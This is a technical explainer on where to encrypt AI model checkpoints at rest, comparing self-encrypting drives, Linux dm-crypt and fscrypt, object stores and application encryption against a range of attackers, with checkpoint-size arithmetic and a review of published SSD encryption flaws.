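# Where to Encrypt AI Training Storage: Drives, Filesystems, Object Stores or the Application

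## How training clusters store weights, and where encryption can happen

Encryption at rest means storing data in a form that only the holder of a secret key can read. In a cluster that trains large AI models, the data most worth protecting this way are the weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A training run occupies thousands of processors for months, and some of them fail, so the run repeatedly saves its weights to storage. Each save, called a checkpoint, contains the weights and whatever else the run needs to resume.

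Engineers can encrypt checkpoints in four places. The drive can encrypt everything written to it. The operating system or filesystem can encrypt data before it reaches the drive. An object store, a service that keeps files as named objects and delivers them over the network, can encrypt what it receives. The training program can also encrypt data before writing it. All four usually use the same cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), so cipher strength is rarely a reason to choose one over another. They differ in how far the data travels as plaintext (readable data) and who can access it along the way.

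### What a checkpoint holds

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster training Llama 3, Meta's language model, had 419 unexpected processor and machine failures over 54 days. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, estimates from Meta's figures that a cluster of 16,000 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) should save about 155 checkpoints a day, or one every 9.3 minutes.

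*LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of a checkpoint: the weights, the optimizer state, configuration files and the state of the random number generator. Optimizer state takes up the most space. The optimizer is the algorithm that changes the weights after each batch of training data, and the usual one, Adam, keeps two running averages, called moments, for every weight. In mixed-precision training, the accelerators compute with a 16-bit copy of each weight, now commonly in a format called bf16, which takes 2 bytes. Adam updates a 32-bit master copy, which takes another 4 bytes, and its two moments take 4 bytes each. The total is 14 bytes per parameter, the figure that Han and colleagues use and that *FastPersist* (Wang, Ruwase and colleagues, 2024) gives. Accounts of training memory, such as *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), often give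 16 bytes because they include 2 bytes for gradients. A checkpoint can leave gradients out because the next batch replaces them.

The worked example from here on is a one-trillion-parameter model trained with Adam on 1,000 hosts. A host is one server with its own memory and several accelerators.

| Quantity | Size |
| --- | --- |
| Full checkpoint (14 bytes × 1 trillion) | 14 TB |
| bf16 weights alone (2 bytes × 1 trillion) | 2 TB |
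| Shard, the part that one host writes | 14 GB |
| Archive of 100 full checkpoints | 1.4 PB |

Each GPU accounts for 3.5 GB of the shard if a host has four GPUs, as in the test machines of *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026). This assumes equal shards, but in the run behind *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), every process wrote its own piece of the optimizer state while one process wrote all the weights. That run also used a different optimizer, Muon, so the 14 bytes do not apply to it. A thief needs only the 2 TB of weights, because running the model takes no optimizer state. The master copy also contains these weights, at higher precision.

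A recent benchmark result provides a check on these sizes. In the MLPerf Storage results of September 2026, a system from Everpure (formerly Pure Storage) wrote the checkpoint of a 1.25-trillion-parameter model from 1,024 simulated accelerators at 877.52 GiB/s over 17.74 seconds, according to StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0*. Multiplying speed by time gives a checkpoint size of 16.7 TB for the write and 18.3 TB for reading it back. At 14 bytes per parameter, the size would be 17.5 TB, which is between the two. At the same write speed, the example's 14 TB would take about 15 seconds. Everpure submitted the result itself, and MLCommons audited it, but StorageReview did not verify it.

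MLCommons' checkpoint sizes for its other benchmark models need more care. It lists its "1T" checkpoint at 15 TB, including 13.2 TB of optimizer state. *The MLPerf Storage Benchmark and Lustre* (Wilson and De Salvador, 2026) gives 18 TB under the same label, which fits a model of 1.25 trillion parameters better. MLCommons lists 105 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model and 912 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model, or about 13 bytes per parameter. If those are binary gigabytes (2³⁰ bytes), which seems more likely, the figure is about 14.

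Saving 155 checkpoints a day at 14 TB each would take 2.2 PB of storage, so any team that keeps 100 deletes most of what it writes. Those 100 checkpoints take up 1.4 PB, a modest archive for a large company. Facebook already needed hundreds of petabytes for its recommendation models' checkpoints when *Check-N-Run* (Eisenman, Matam and colleagues, 2020) described its system.

### From accelerator to drive and back

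One host's 14 GB starts in the memory of its accelerators and is copied first to the host's ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues explain that this is because a drive needs a buffer it can copy from directly. On common hardware, that means page-locked host memory, which the operating system keeps at a fixed physical address. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) explains that the large arrays of weights and moments need no conversion because they are already contiguous bytes. The training program converts only the small remainder and adds a header that gives each array's position in the file.

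Once the snapshot is in host memory, training can continue while a background process writes it out. At Facebook, the pause for the snapshot took less than 0.4 percent of training time. The writing takes longer. VAST Data's *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, a storage vendor's study of 40 production runs, reports that such checkpoints are written to shared storage at 50 to 200 GB/s. At that rate, the example's 14 TB would take between 70 seconds and almost five minutes, and at least part of the checkpoint would stay in the memory of the 1,000 hosts until the write finished.

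Some checkpoint data may never reach a drive. Han and colleagues built a system that keeps small incremental checkpoints in local memory and copies them to a neighboring host, so that training loses little time when a single machine breaks. It sends full checkpoints to remote storage less often. Encryption in a drive or a storage service does not protect the copy on the neighboring host.

When the background process writes to a file, the data normally go first into the page cache, the memory where the operating system keeps recently used file contents. A program can bypass this cache by opening the file with the O_DIRECT flag. The shard may then go to a drive inside the host, as a fast first copy, or over the network to an object store or a parallel filesystem such as Lustre. A parallel filesystem spreads files over many storage servers and keeps their names and locations on separate metadata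 servers. Storage servers also have their own caches. Finally, the drive's controller writes the bytes to flash chips or magnetic platters.

A restart reverses the save process. Each host reads the header, then the small remainder, then the arrays, loading them first into host memory and then onto the accelerators. Gossman and colleagues found that the checkpointing systems they reviewed read strictly one file at a time. Any decryption happens during this load, while the whole cluster is idle.

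The four encryption layers sit on this path as follows, from the training program at the top to the storage media at the bottom.

| Encryption layer | Where plaintext turns into ciphertext | What gets only ciphertext |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training application | In the program's own memory, before it writes | Page cache, local drive, network, storage servers, their drives |
| Operating system or filesystem on the host | Usually between the page cache and the drive or network | Local drive, or the network and everything beyond it |
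| Object store | On the storage servers, after the data arrive | The store's drives |
| Self-encrypting drive | In the drive's controller | The flash chips or platters |

The second row depends on where the software runs. Linux's disk encryption, dm-crypt, protects a training host's local drive when it runs on that host. An administrator can also run it on a storage server, but then the data cross the network and enter the server before dm-crypt encrypts them. Encryption on the compute host is called client-side, and encryption by the storage service after it receives plaintext is called server-side. Ceph, an open-source storage system, offers client-side encryption for its virtual disks. A driver on each host encrypts the data, and the storage servers handle only ciphertext.

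### Data keys and wrapping keys

Large storage systems tend to use two levels of key. A data key encrypts the data, often just one file or object, and a wrapping key encrypts only data keys. A key management service holds the wrapping keys and decrypts data keys for callers it authorizes. A single key for the whole archive would be simpler, but anyone who obtained it could read all 1.4 PB, and replacing it would mean decrypting and rewriting the entire archive.

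In envelope encryption, a host saving its 14 GB shard generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts the shard with it. The host sends the data key, but not the shard, to the key management service. The service encrypts the data key under a wrapping key that never leaves the service, and returns a wrapped key of a few dozen bytes. The host stores the wrapped key next to the encrypted shard and erases the plain data key from its memory. After a crash, a replacement host reads the wrapped key and sends it to the service. The service checks that this host may use the wrapping key, then returns the plain data key, which the host uses to decrypt the shard.

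With one data key per shard, the archive has 100,000 wrapped keys, totaling a few megabytes. Rewrapping these keys, which means encrypting them under a new wrapping key, leaves the 1.4 PB of data unchanged. But the number of keys depends on how the software splits its files. TorchSnapshot, a checkpointing library that Gossman and colleagues tested, splits large arrays into 512 MB files by default. This would turn each shard into nearly 30 files, and the archive would have almost three million keys if each file had its own.

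### AES-XTS

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, regardless of key length. A mode of operation is a rule for applying AES to longer data, and the usual mode for disks is AES-XTS. Disks store data in fixed-size sectors, typically 4,096 bytes today. Standard disk encryption has no room beside a sector for extra data, so the ciphertext must be exactly as long as the plaintext.

XTS uses two keys, K₁ and K₂. In the notation of Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, lightly simplified, it turns the 16-byte plaintext block P at position j of sector number N into the ciphertext block C like this:

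C = E(K₁, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T, with T = E(K₂, N) · αʲ

Here E is AES encryption, and ⊕ combines two bit strings, giving 1 wherever they differ. The software first encrypts the sector number with K₂. It then multiplies the result by a constant α j times, using arithmetic defined on 128-bit strings, to get a value T specific to this position on the disk. It combines T with the plaintext using ⊕, encrypts the result with K₁, and combines T with the output using ⊕ again. The same 16 bytes therefore encrypt differently at each position on the disk.

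But T depends only on the place, so when a program rewrites a sector, any block whose plaintext hasn't changed produces the same ciphertext. For example, if a sector begins with blocks A and B, and the next version begins with A and D, someone who has both ciphertexts can tell that the first block stayed the same and the second changed, but not what either contains. Harnik, Ofer and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Block Storage Encryption with Virtual Disks*, describe this leak and point out that old versions survive in snapshots of virtual disks and on flash drives, which keep overwritten data until an internal clean-up removes it.

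Checkpoints may leak more this way than one would expect, even though training updates every weight of a language model at every step. Neighboring bf16 values lie 0.4 to 0.8 percent apart. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, most layers took about 200 steps to change by an average of roughly 0.1 percent. After such a change, many weights would still round to the same bf16 value, and some 16-byte blocks, which hold eight weights each, would repeat exactly. This is an inference from their numbers, and nobody seems to have measured it on encrypted checkpoints. The leak would matter most on a local drive where each checkpoint overwrites the last one in place. It would show an observer which parts of the model changed, which is far less than revealing the weights themselves.

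The lack of any check against tampering looks like the more serious weakness. XTS decrypts any ciphertext to something, so if an attacker alters one block on the disk, the host reads back 16 bytes of random-looking garbage and gets no error. An attacker with two versions of a sector can also combine blocks from both, and Harnik and colleagues note that the mixture decrypts cleanly into data that nobody ever wrote. *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity* (2018) uses the term "poor man's authentication" for the only defense left, a user who notices that a file has turned to garbage. That works tolerably for a letter, but is less reliable for a file of a trillion numbers. Eight random weights might cause a sudden jump in the training error, but eight slightly outdated ones would probably go unnoticed.

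The designers of XTS deliberately left out an authentication tag because it would have made the encrypted data larger than the original. Dworkin (2010) explains this choice in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, the document with which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved XTS. He adds that XTS still resists manipulation better than the other approved modes that only hide data. In *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026), NIST announced a draft update to the approval on September 3, with comments open until October 16. The draft clarifies the mode's scope of use and its limits, including how much data one key may cover.

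### AES-GCM

AES-GCM both hides data and detects tampering, using a little extra space. It encrypts a running counter to produce a stream of random-looking bits, combines that stream with the plaintext, and computes a 16-byte tag over the ciphertext. On reading, the software recomputes the tag and rejects the data if it does not match. The counter starts from a nonce, usually 12 bytes long, which must be different for every message encrypted under the same key. If a nonce repeats, two messages get the same stream, and an attacker can combine their ciphertexts to cancel it out and get the difference between the plaintexts. Harnik and colleagues call the mode completely insecure in that case. XTS loses much less security under this kind of reuse, which is a good reason to use it where software must repeatedly overwrite the same location and has nowhere to store a nonce.

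A program that writes whole files has room to store a nonce and a tag with each piece of data. If it splits a 14 GB shard into 1 MiB pieces, the nonces and tags add about 370 KB, or less than 0.003 percent. Each tag can also cover the checkpoint's number and the piece's position, which lets the program detect an old or misplaced piece.

### Seven attackers and one rule

Brož and Sedláček observe that the simplest threat model for disk encryption is a stolen device, which gives the attacker one look at the ciphertext, while real attackers may get repeated access and may change what they find. For a training cluster the range is wider still. Seven attackers are enough to separate the four layers:

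- The drive thief carries off a drive, or buys a discarded one, and reads it elsewhere.
- The intruder at a running machine has physical access to a server that is switched on, with its drives unlocked.
- The storage operator administers the storage service and controls its servers.
- The holder of stolen storage credentials sends the service requests that look legitimate.
- The other user on the same host has an ordinary account or job on a training machine, without administrator rights.
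- The attacker with root on a training host has full control of its operating system.
- The authorized insider has permission to read the weights and abuses it.

Encryption at any of the four layers protects data only from people who reach it below the point of decryption, meaning closer to the storage media on the path from training program to drive. This rule decides most comparisons between the layers. Someone who steals a drive gets the data below all four, so encryption at any of them protects against the theft. No layer protects against someone who can obtain its key or get a service to use the key for them, wherever they are. Protection from the storage operator depends on where encryption happens. *File and disk encryption* (2024), a Masaryk University lecture, warns that with server-side encryption the server can access the decrypted data, whereas client-side encryption is end to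 end. An operator who controls the server can therefore read the weights under server-side encryption, but has only ciphertext under client-side encryption, provided the keys stay out of reach.

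## The case for encrypting in the drive

Encryption in the drive needs no change anywhere else in the cluster. A self-encrypting drive passes all data through an AES circuit between its host connection and its flash chips, so the training program, the filesystem and the object store still read and write plaintext.

The host's processors do none of the encryption either. In the worked example, 155 checkpoints a day send about 2.2 TB through each host, and a self-encrypting drive can encrypt this as fast as it arrives. The Storage Developer Conference, an industry meeting, describes such drives as encrypting continuously at interface speed. Meijer and van Gastel, who criticize the drives in *Self-encrypting deception*, a study from Radboud University in the Netherlands, agree that the encryption adds essentially no computing load. The drives they examined encrypted everything even when the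 owner had set no password, so turning protection on did not slow them down. Meijer and van Gastel also argue that processors with built-in AES instructions have since ended the drives' speed advantage over software.

Disposal may be the better argument today. Kioxia's CM10 drives, which selected customers were testing in August 2026, hold up to 61.44 TB, according to StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2026* (2026). Twenty-three of them could hold the example's whole 1.4 PB archive, without spare copies, and one has room for four full checkpoints. Before such a drive goes to a recycler or back to its manufacturer, someone has to make the weights unreadable. Overwriting 61 TB takes hours, while a cryptographic erase destroys only the media encryption key, a few dozen bytes, and leaves ciphertext without a key on the chips.

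### From credential to plaintext

The drive generates its own media encryption key and stores it only in encrypted form, under a wrapping key that depends on a credential from outside. The credential is a password, though in a data center it can be a long random string that no person types. Cox (2015) shows these steps in a diagram from the Flash Memory Summit. The host sends the credential, a one-way calculation turns it into the wrapping key, the wrapping key decrypts the media encryption key, and the drive loads that key into its AES circuit.

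The best-known specification for this is Opal, from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry standards body. TCG and NVM Express' *TCG Storage Opal and NVMe* compares TCG's core specification to a menu, with a profile such as Opal being a selection from it. Opal lets an owner divide a drive into locking ranges, each a run of consecutive blocks with its own media encryption key. A global range covers the remaining blocks. Each range can have several credentials, which can also open other ranges. A drive that stores only checkpoints needs just the global range, while separate ranges are useful if two customers share a drive.

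*TCG-compliant SEDs*, the documentation of an open-source tool, explains that each range has a setting that determines whether the drive locks it after a power cycle. With locking on, the drive starts up with no usable media encryption key and does not read or write the range until the host sends the credential. If the operating system is on the locked drive, no software is running yet to send the credential. Cox describes Opal's solution, a small readable area called the shadow MBR, which contains a program that unlocks the ranges before the operating system starts.

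Buying self-encrypting drives is therefore not enough to protect data from theft. Until someone sets a credential and turns locking on, the drive can decrypt its own data and will do so for anyone who plugs it in. Cryptographic erase still works on such a drive.

Once a range is unlocked, the media encryption key stays in the controller's memory and the drive decrypts every read. The drive checks the credential only when it unlocks the range, and an ordinary read command has no field for a password, so the drive cannot distinguish the training program from a thief's copying tool running on the same server. The range locks again when the host sends a lock command or the drive loses power, and both may be rare in a cluster that trains for months. Restarting the operating system often leaves the drive powered. Meijer and van Gastel also point to a demonstrated hot-plug attack, in which an intruder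 moves a running drive's data connection to another computer without interrupting its power.

### Unlocking thousands of drives unattended

If each of the 1,000 hosts has eight drives, someone would have to enter 8,000 passwords after a power failure, so data centers need software to unlock the drives. Typically, a small service on each host starts at boot, proves the host's identity to a key server over the network, fetches a separate credential for each drive and sends it to that drive. The training job starts only after that. The key server must not keep its own data on drives that it has to unlock, or a full power failure would leave the whole cluster locked.

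The remaining protection against theft then depends on where the credential is stored. If it is in a file on the server's boot disk, a thief who pulls out one data drive gets only ciphertext, but a thief who takes the whole server can switch it on and let it unlock its own drives. A Trusted Platform Module, a security chip on the server's main board, can tie the credential to that machine and its software. This protects drives removed from the machine, but a stolen server still unlocks its drives when it starts. A key server in the same rack has the same weakness on a larger scale, because anyone who takes the rack gets both the drives and their credentials.

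A key server elsewhere avoids this if it responds only to servers at their expected place in the network. It also lets the operator withdraw a missing rack's credentials before anyone switches the rack on. But a compromised host can still request its own credentials. Trusted Computing Group (2024) gave a related reason for starting work on keys that several outside parties must authorize: splitting responsibility among systems makes it less likely that one compromised system exposes the data.

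### Erasing a drive by destroying its key

The current US guidance is Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), which replaced NIST's 2014 edition on September 26, 2025. For most erasing techniques, the new edition refers readers to the industry standard IEEE 2883, to National Security Agency specifications, or to a standard that their own organization has approved. Cryptographic erase is the exception, and NIST (2025) says that the new edition collects its advice on the technique in a dedicated section, widens the types of keys that owners may destroy, explains how to destroy them, and clarifies when the technique may be acceptable with keys managed outside the drive.

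Managing credentials outside the drive matters when a drive fails completely. A drive that no longer accepts commands cannot delete its own key, but it has lost power and is therefore locked, so the owner can destroy the credential on the key server instead. This is as good as an erase only if the media encryption key cannot be recovered without the credential.

NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* bulletin says that the new edition addresses how to establish trust in a vendor's implementation. The biggest buyers mostly lack that trust. Data-center operators and their suppliers share hardware designs through the Open Compute Project (OCP). Its specification for L.O.C.K., a key-handling design, says that cloud providers by default destroy drives that leave service because they generally do not consider the drives' own erase functions trustworthy (OCP, 2025). The specification cites the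 Radboud study for this distrust.

### What the Radboud researchers found

Meijer and van Gastel examined nine solid-state drives from three manufacturers, which together made roughly 60 percent of the SSDs sold between 2014 and 2018. They assumed an attacker who has stolen a drive that is switched off and locked, and who does not know the password. A self-encrypting drive should stop this attacker.

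For every drive except the Samsung T5, the researchers first obtained the firmware, the software that runs on the drive's controller. They downloaded it from some manufacturers and read it out of other drives' memory through JTAG, a debugging port that gives direct control of a chip. The Crucial MX300's JTAG port was switched off, so they rewrote a small flash chip holding part of its startup code and used that to install modified firmware. They then traced the code that handles an unlock request and checked nine properties, such as whether the media encryption key depends on the password.

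| Drive | Verdict | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crucial MX100, MX200 | Compromised | The key did not depend on the password |
| Crucial MX300 | Compromised | An all-zero password opened a stored copy of the key that unlocks every range |
| Sandisk X600 | Probably compromised | A similar copy existed in almost every configuration |
| Samsung 840 EVO, 850 EVO | Depends on settings | Opal's key scheme was sound, but one mode of an older password feature was not |
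| Samsung 950 PRO | Probably safe | Same design as the 850 EVO, but its users are unlikely to choose the older feature |
| Samsung T3, T5 (portable) | Compromised | The key did not depend on the password |

The MX100 firmware compared a hash of the password with a stored value and unlocked the drive if they matched. Decryption did not use the password, so when the researchers changed the comparison through JTAG to always succeed, the drive opened with any password.

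The MX300 did derive a key from the password, but every credential led to the same intermediate key, which decrypted the media encryption keys of all protected ranges. During a normal setup, the firmware also stored this intermediate key in 18 credential slots under a password of 32 zero bytes. Samsung's 840 EVO shows that Opal can work properly. It had tables for 14 credentials and nine ranges, and a credential could decrypt a range's key only if the tables had an entry for that pair. Even so, about one in 20 updates left an old, unprotected copy of the drive's keys elsewhere in flash, which normal office use overwrote within about a week.

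The researchers had neither firmware nor a debugging port for the T5, but they could use a manufacturer's command to copy the drive's encrypted key file in and out. They saved one version before setting a password and one after. Because the drive encrypted this file with AES-XTS, they could replace a single 16-byte block in the new version with the same block from the old one. The drive accepted the mixed file and unlocked. This is not a practical attack by itself, because a thief would not have the older version, but it confirmed that the password played no part in decryption. It is also a real example of the block-mixing weakness in XTS, in the file that was supposed to protect the drive's keys.

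Meijer and van Gastel blame the standards for much of this. Opal requires drives to support many combinations of credentials and ranges, and TCG had published no reference implementation. Compliance tests checked only how a drive responded to commands, which is the same whether the drive merely compares passwords or needs the password to decrypt the data.

### Do certified data-center drives do better?

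All nine drives were made for personal computers or as portable storage, and none was a data-center model. Seagate, whose drives were not in the study, said in May 2019 that its Opal and Enterprise drives had certified protections against the threats in the study. (Enterprise is TCG's other main profile, written for servers.) CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published Seagate's statement in a notice that also lists Western Digital, which owned Sandisk at the time, as affected.

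Certification does address the right attacker. Common Criteria's *collaborative Protection Profile for Full Drive Encryption*, a set of requirements for security evaluations, covers a lost device that contains storage. An appendix covers how to describe a product's key management, so evaluators should look beyond the command tests that the researchers criticized. An evaluation that traced the keys from the password to the AES circuit should have caught the MX100's flaw.

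There is much less independent evidence about the drives themselves. Keysight, a testing company, evaluated an SK hynix data-center SSD under S.A.F.E., OCP's program of outside firmware reviews, and called its security architecture outstanding. But the account in Pipeline is Keysight's own announcement, and its praise and the customer's thanks are poor substitutes for published findings. Nobody seems to have published a teardown of certified data-center drives comparable to the Radboud work.

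Huffman and Prewitt (2024), engineers at Google and Microsoft, which buy these drives in bulk, sound unconvinced. They told a storage conference that implementations "vary in quality", that auditing them is a chore, and that fixing them after deployment is "herculean". They were introducing L.O.C.K. and had a reason to stress the problem, but Google and Microsoft also pay for the drives they destroy. A certified drive is probably a better choice than the consumer models in the study, though how much better is unknown. A buyer storing weights worth stealing should ask to see the key design and an outside review of the firmware.

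### Key Per I/O

An ordinary self-encrypting drive generates a few keys and ties each to a run of blocks. Key Per I/O lets the host supply many keys and choose one for every read or write. TCG developed it with NVM Express, the organization behind NVMe, the usual interface for fast SSDs. The NVMe part lets drives use keys from the host but leaves the method of delivering them to other specifications, as Trusted Computing Group's *Key Per I/O Security Subsystem Class (SSC) Specification FAQ* (2024) explains, and TCG supplies one such method. It works like this:

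1. The host activates the feature. Hibbard (2023), in *Key Per IO*, warns that the drive then loses the keys it had generated for the affected namespaces, the logical divisions of an NVMe drive. Any data already there become unreadable.
2. The host and the drive agree on a wrapping key. According to Knight (2022), in *Key Per IO*, they can start from a secret installed at the factory or from public-key cryptography.
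3. The host gets media encryption keys from a key manager and sends them to the drive in wrapped form, each with a number called a key tag.
4. The drive unwraps the keys into temporary memory.
5. Each read or write command includes a key tag, and the drive uses the matching key.

The drive never writes these keys to its flash chips, so they are lost when it loses power. *Fine Grain Encryption Control For Enterprise Applications* (Hategekimana and Knight, 2021) describes erasing a single object by deleting its key from the key manager and the drive. If a drive has failed, it no longer holds any keys, so the owner only has to delete the key manager's copies. NVM Express' *Enhancing Data Encryption Capabilities in the Data Center* also presents the physical separation of keys from data as a benefit for operators with many customers.

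Key Per IO loses the simplicity that made drive encryption attractive, because storage software must now fetch keys, load them and put the right tag on every command. *Fine Grain Encryption Using Key Per IO* (Hategekimana, 2023) notes that the specifications leave this host software to whoever builds the system. With one key per shard, the example's archive has 100,000 keys, or about 4,300 for each of the 23 drives if no shard is split across drives. A drive that supports fewer tags would need its keys swapped in and out. The data still reach the drive as plaintext, so a storage operator can read them as before.

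The Trusted Computing Group published version 1.00 of its Key Per I/O specification, *TCG Storage Security Subsystem Class (SSC)*, in September 2023. Three years later, there is still little public evidence of drives that support it. StorageNewsletter's list of security options for Kioxia's new CM10 includes self-encryption and a planned version for FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, but not Key Per I/O.

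### L.O.C.K.

The Open Compute Project's L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management) responds to the flaws the Radboud study found. It moves control of media encryption keys from the manufacturer's firmware to a separate block on the controller chip. The block extends Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that verifies the chip's startup. Its hardware design and code are meant to be open, so outsiders can check one implementation instead of a different secret one for each drive model.

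OCP's threat model assumes an attacker with the resources of a state, who steals a drive, takes it apart and runs any firmware on it, even firmware signed with the manufacturer's stolen keys. Under that assumption, a password check in firmware is worthless. The block therefore combines several secrets, and all of them must be present before it can produce a media encryption key:

- The data protection key comes from the owner. In an Opal drive, the user's password can protect it, and with Key Per I/O it can be the key that the host supplies.
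- The epoch key belongs to the drive. The block computes it from one secret in flash memory and another in fuses, tiny links on the chip that can be blown once and never restored.
- Optional multi-party keys depend on outside parties, each of which must send its own access key.

The block sends the finished key straight to the AES circuit. Drive firmware can request this transfer but never has access to the key, and a power cycle clears it.

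To erase the drive, firmware destroys the secret in flash. For a stronger erase, it then blows every fuse in the slot that holds the other secret, which even a well-equipped laboratory would struggle to reverse. A drive has four to 16 of these slots, so it can perform the stronger erase only a limited number of times. OCP hopes these erasure methods will persuade cloud providers to reuse drives rather than destroy them.

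Multi-party keys also help if a whole rack is stolen. A remote key service can encrypt its access key so that only the block inside the drive can decrypt it. The host passes along the encrypted key, but neither an attacker who controls the host nor a thief who takes the rack can read it. Once the drive is unlocked, however, it returns decrypted data for every read request, as any other drive would.

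Some risk remains in the manufacturer's firmware, which still assigns keys to locking ranges and must call the block correctly. OCP therefore expects each product to undergo a S.A.F.E. review. *OCP LOCK Integration* (Halvorsen, Lundin and Andersen, 2025) shows how firmware can translate existing Opal and Key Per I/O commands into calls to the block. But L.O.C.K. mixes a secret from the drive into every key a host supplies, which one Common Criteria requirement currently forbids. To meet that requirement, a manufacturer may have to leave out Key Per I/O.

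Kelly (2025) lists Google, Kioxia, Microsoft, Samsung and Solidigm as contributors to the drafts, and OCP released version 1.0 in September 2025. Microsoft says Caliptra 2.1 implements it, and OCP says Google and Microsoft are committed to using it in their storage products. Trusted Computing Group published the matching host standards in 2026. The first *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026), for multi-party authorization, came out on April 27. A second *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026), Epoch Key Purge, followed on August 7. It appears to be the result of the work on fuse-based erasure that Trusted Computing Group (2025) announced.

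Certification is still in progress. CHIPS Alliance (2026), the open-hardware group that hosts Caliptra's code, lists an October 15, 2026 talk by two Samsung engineers about the gaps between L.O.C.K. and the FIPS requirements and their work to close them. No manufacturer appears to have announced a certified L.O.C.K. drive, so a cluster built this autumn will probably have to rely on the manufacturer's own firmware to handle keys.

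## The case for encrypting in the operating system or filesystem

When the host's software encrypts the weights, their secrecy no longer depends on drive firmware, because a flaw in the drive's locking exposes only ciphertext. Anyone can also read the encryption code in Linux, without the work that the Radboud researchers needed to access drive firmware.

An operator can check the output as well as the code. fscrypt, Linux's encryption for individual files, stores a random nonce with each file and returns it on request. A tester who has the key and the nonce can calculate the expected ciphertext and compare it with what is on the raw drive. *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, in the October 2025 Linux kernel documentation, suggests using the nonce in automated tests. Command tests could not reveal that the Crucial MX100's encryption key was independent of the password, but this comparison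 would expose the same mistake in fscrypt.

The operator also generates the keys and can keep them on its own key server. The same setup works on drives from any manufacturer, and the operator can fix a flaw by updating the kernel instead of installing new firmware for each drive model. With filesystem encryption, each project can have its own key, and a host that never receives a project's key cannot read that project's checkpoints.

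People often confuse three designs that protect against different attackers.

| Design | Examples | What one top-level key covers | What a remote storage server receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block encryption | dm-crypt with LUKS | A whole volume | Plaintext, if the encryption runs on that server |
| Local filesystem encryption | fscrypt on ext4, ZFS native encryption | A directory tree or dataset | Plaintext, if the encryption runs on that server |
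| Encryption in a parallel filesystem's client | Lustre, IBM Storage Scale | A directory tree, or the files that a policy selects | Ciphertext and some readable metadata |

### One key per volume: dm-crypt and LUKS

dm-crypt is a layer in the Linux kernel that makes an encrypted drive or partition look like an ordinary one. When a host saves its 14 GB shard to a local drive, the training program normally writes plaintext into the page cache. The filesystem chooses the blocks that the file will occupy and later sends the pages there. dm-crypt encrypts each sector on the way, usually with AES-XTS and the sector's number, and passes the ciphertext to the drive. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-crypt*, as of November 2025, gives a default sector size of 512 bytes and a maximum of 4,096. The shard therefore takes 27 million sector encryptions at the default size, or 3.4 million at the maximum.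 Speed also depends on dm-crypt's internal queues, whose cost Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has measured.

The same documentation recommends setting up dm-crypt with LUKS (Linux Unified Key Setup). LUKS puts a header on the drive. The header has several key slots, each containing the volume key encrypted under a different passphrase or key file. An administrator can replace a passphrase without re-encrypting the data, and LUKS can re-encrypt a volume while it is in use. At startup, the host needs one of these secrets from a key server, just as it needs a credential for a self-encrypting drive. The volume key then stays in kernel memory until someone closes the volume.

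The filesystem's records are inside the encrypted volume, so a drive thief sees no file names, sizes or timestamps. Discard requests, which identify freed blocks to a flash drive, can leak a little information. dm-crypt ignores these requests by default because passing them on can reveal how much space is in use and which filesystem the volume contains. A host that deletes old checkpoints all day has a good reason to allow them, since they help the drive reuse its space and learning how full the drive was would not help a thief much.

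When dm-crypt runs on a training host's own drive, no data crosses the network. If it runs on a storage server instead, the storage operator can read the weights even when the connection is also encrypted, because the server holds both the plaintext and the volume key in memory. Block encryption also cannot separate projects on a shared volume, because one key unlocks the entire device, according to the README of the *fscrypt* setup tool.

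### From master key to file key: fscrypt

fscrypt works inside the filesystem, so it can use different keys for different directories. An administrator marks an empty directory as encrypted and loads a master key, and the kernel then encrypts every regular file that programs create there. It cannot encrypt existing files in place. Moving an old checkpoint into the directory creates an encrypted copy and deletes the original, whose plaintext may remain recoverable from the drive. The encrypted directory should therefore exist before the first checkpoint.

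The kernel derives a separate key for each file, under the current version of fscrypt's rules (v2) and its default settings:

1. The operator's software generates a random master key of at least 32 bytes, or fetches one from a key server, and gives it to the kernel. A password will not do, because the kernel does nothing to strengthen a weak secret.
2. When the training program creates a shard file, the kernel generates a random 16-byte nonce and stores it unencrypted in the file's metadata.
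3. The kernel computes the file key with HKDF-SHA512, a standard one-way function that turns one secret into many independent keys:

   file key = HKDF-SHA512(master key, "fscrypt\0" ‖ context byte ‖ nonce)

Here ‖ joins strings of bytes, and \0 is a zero byte. The context byte identifies the key's purpose, so a key for file contents is never the same as a key for another use.
4. For AES-256-XTS, the result is 64 bytes long. In the XTS formula, the first half is K₁ and the second half is K₂.
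5. The kernel encrypts the file in units, usually of 4,096 bytes. It uses each unit's position in the file where dm-crypt would use a sector number.

The example's archive would need one master key and 100,000 nonces, which take up 1.6 MB. Someone who obtains a single file key can read that file but cannot recover the master key. The older v1 rules lacked this protection because they produced each file key by encrypting the master key with AES, using the nonce as the AES key. Since the nonce is readable on the drive, anyone with one file key could recover the master key and open every file in the tree. Public code did not prevent that mistake, but the documentation now describes it and recommends v2 for all new directories.

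Unlike envelope encryption, key derivation doesn't require the filesystem to store wrapped data keys. The kernel developers chose derivation because wrapped keys would take up more room in each file's metadata. They also saw no need for the kernel to support changing master keys. An operator can still have a key management service wrap the master key, and rewrapping that one key is easy. But a new master key produces different file keys, so switching to one means re-encrypting the files.

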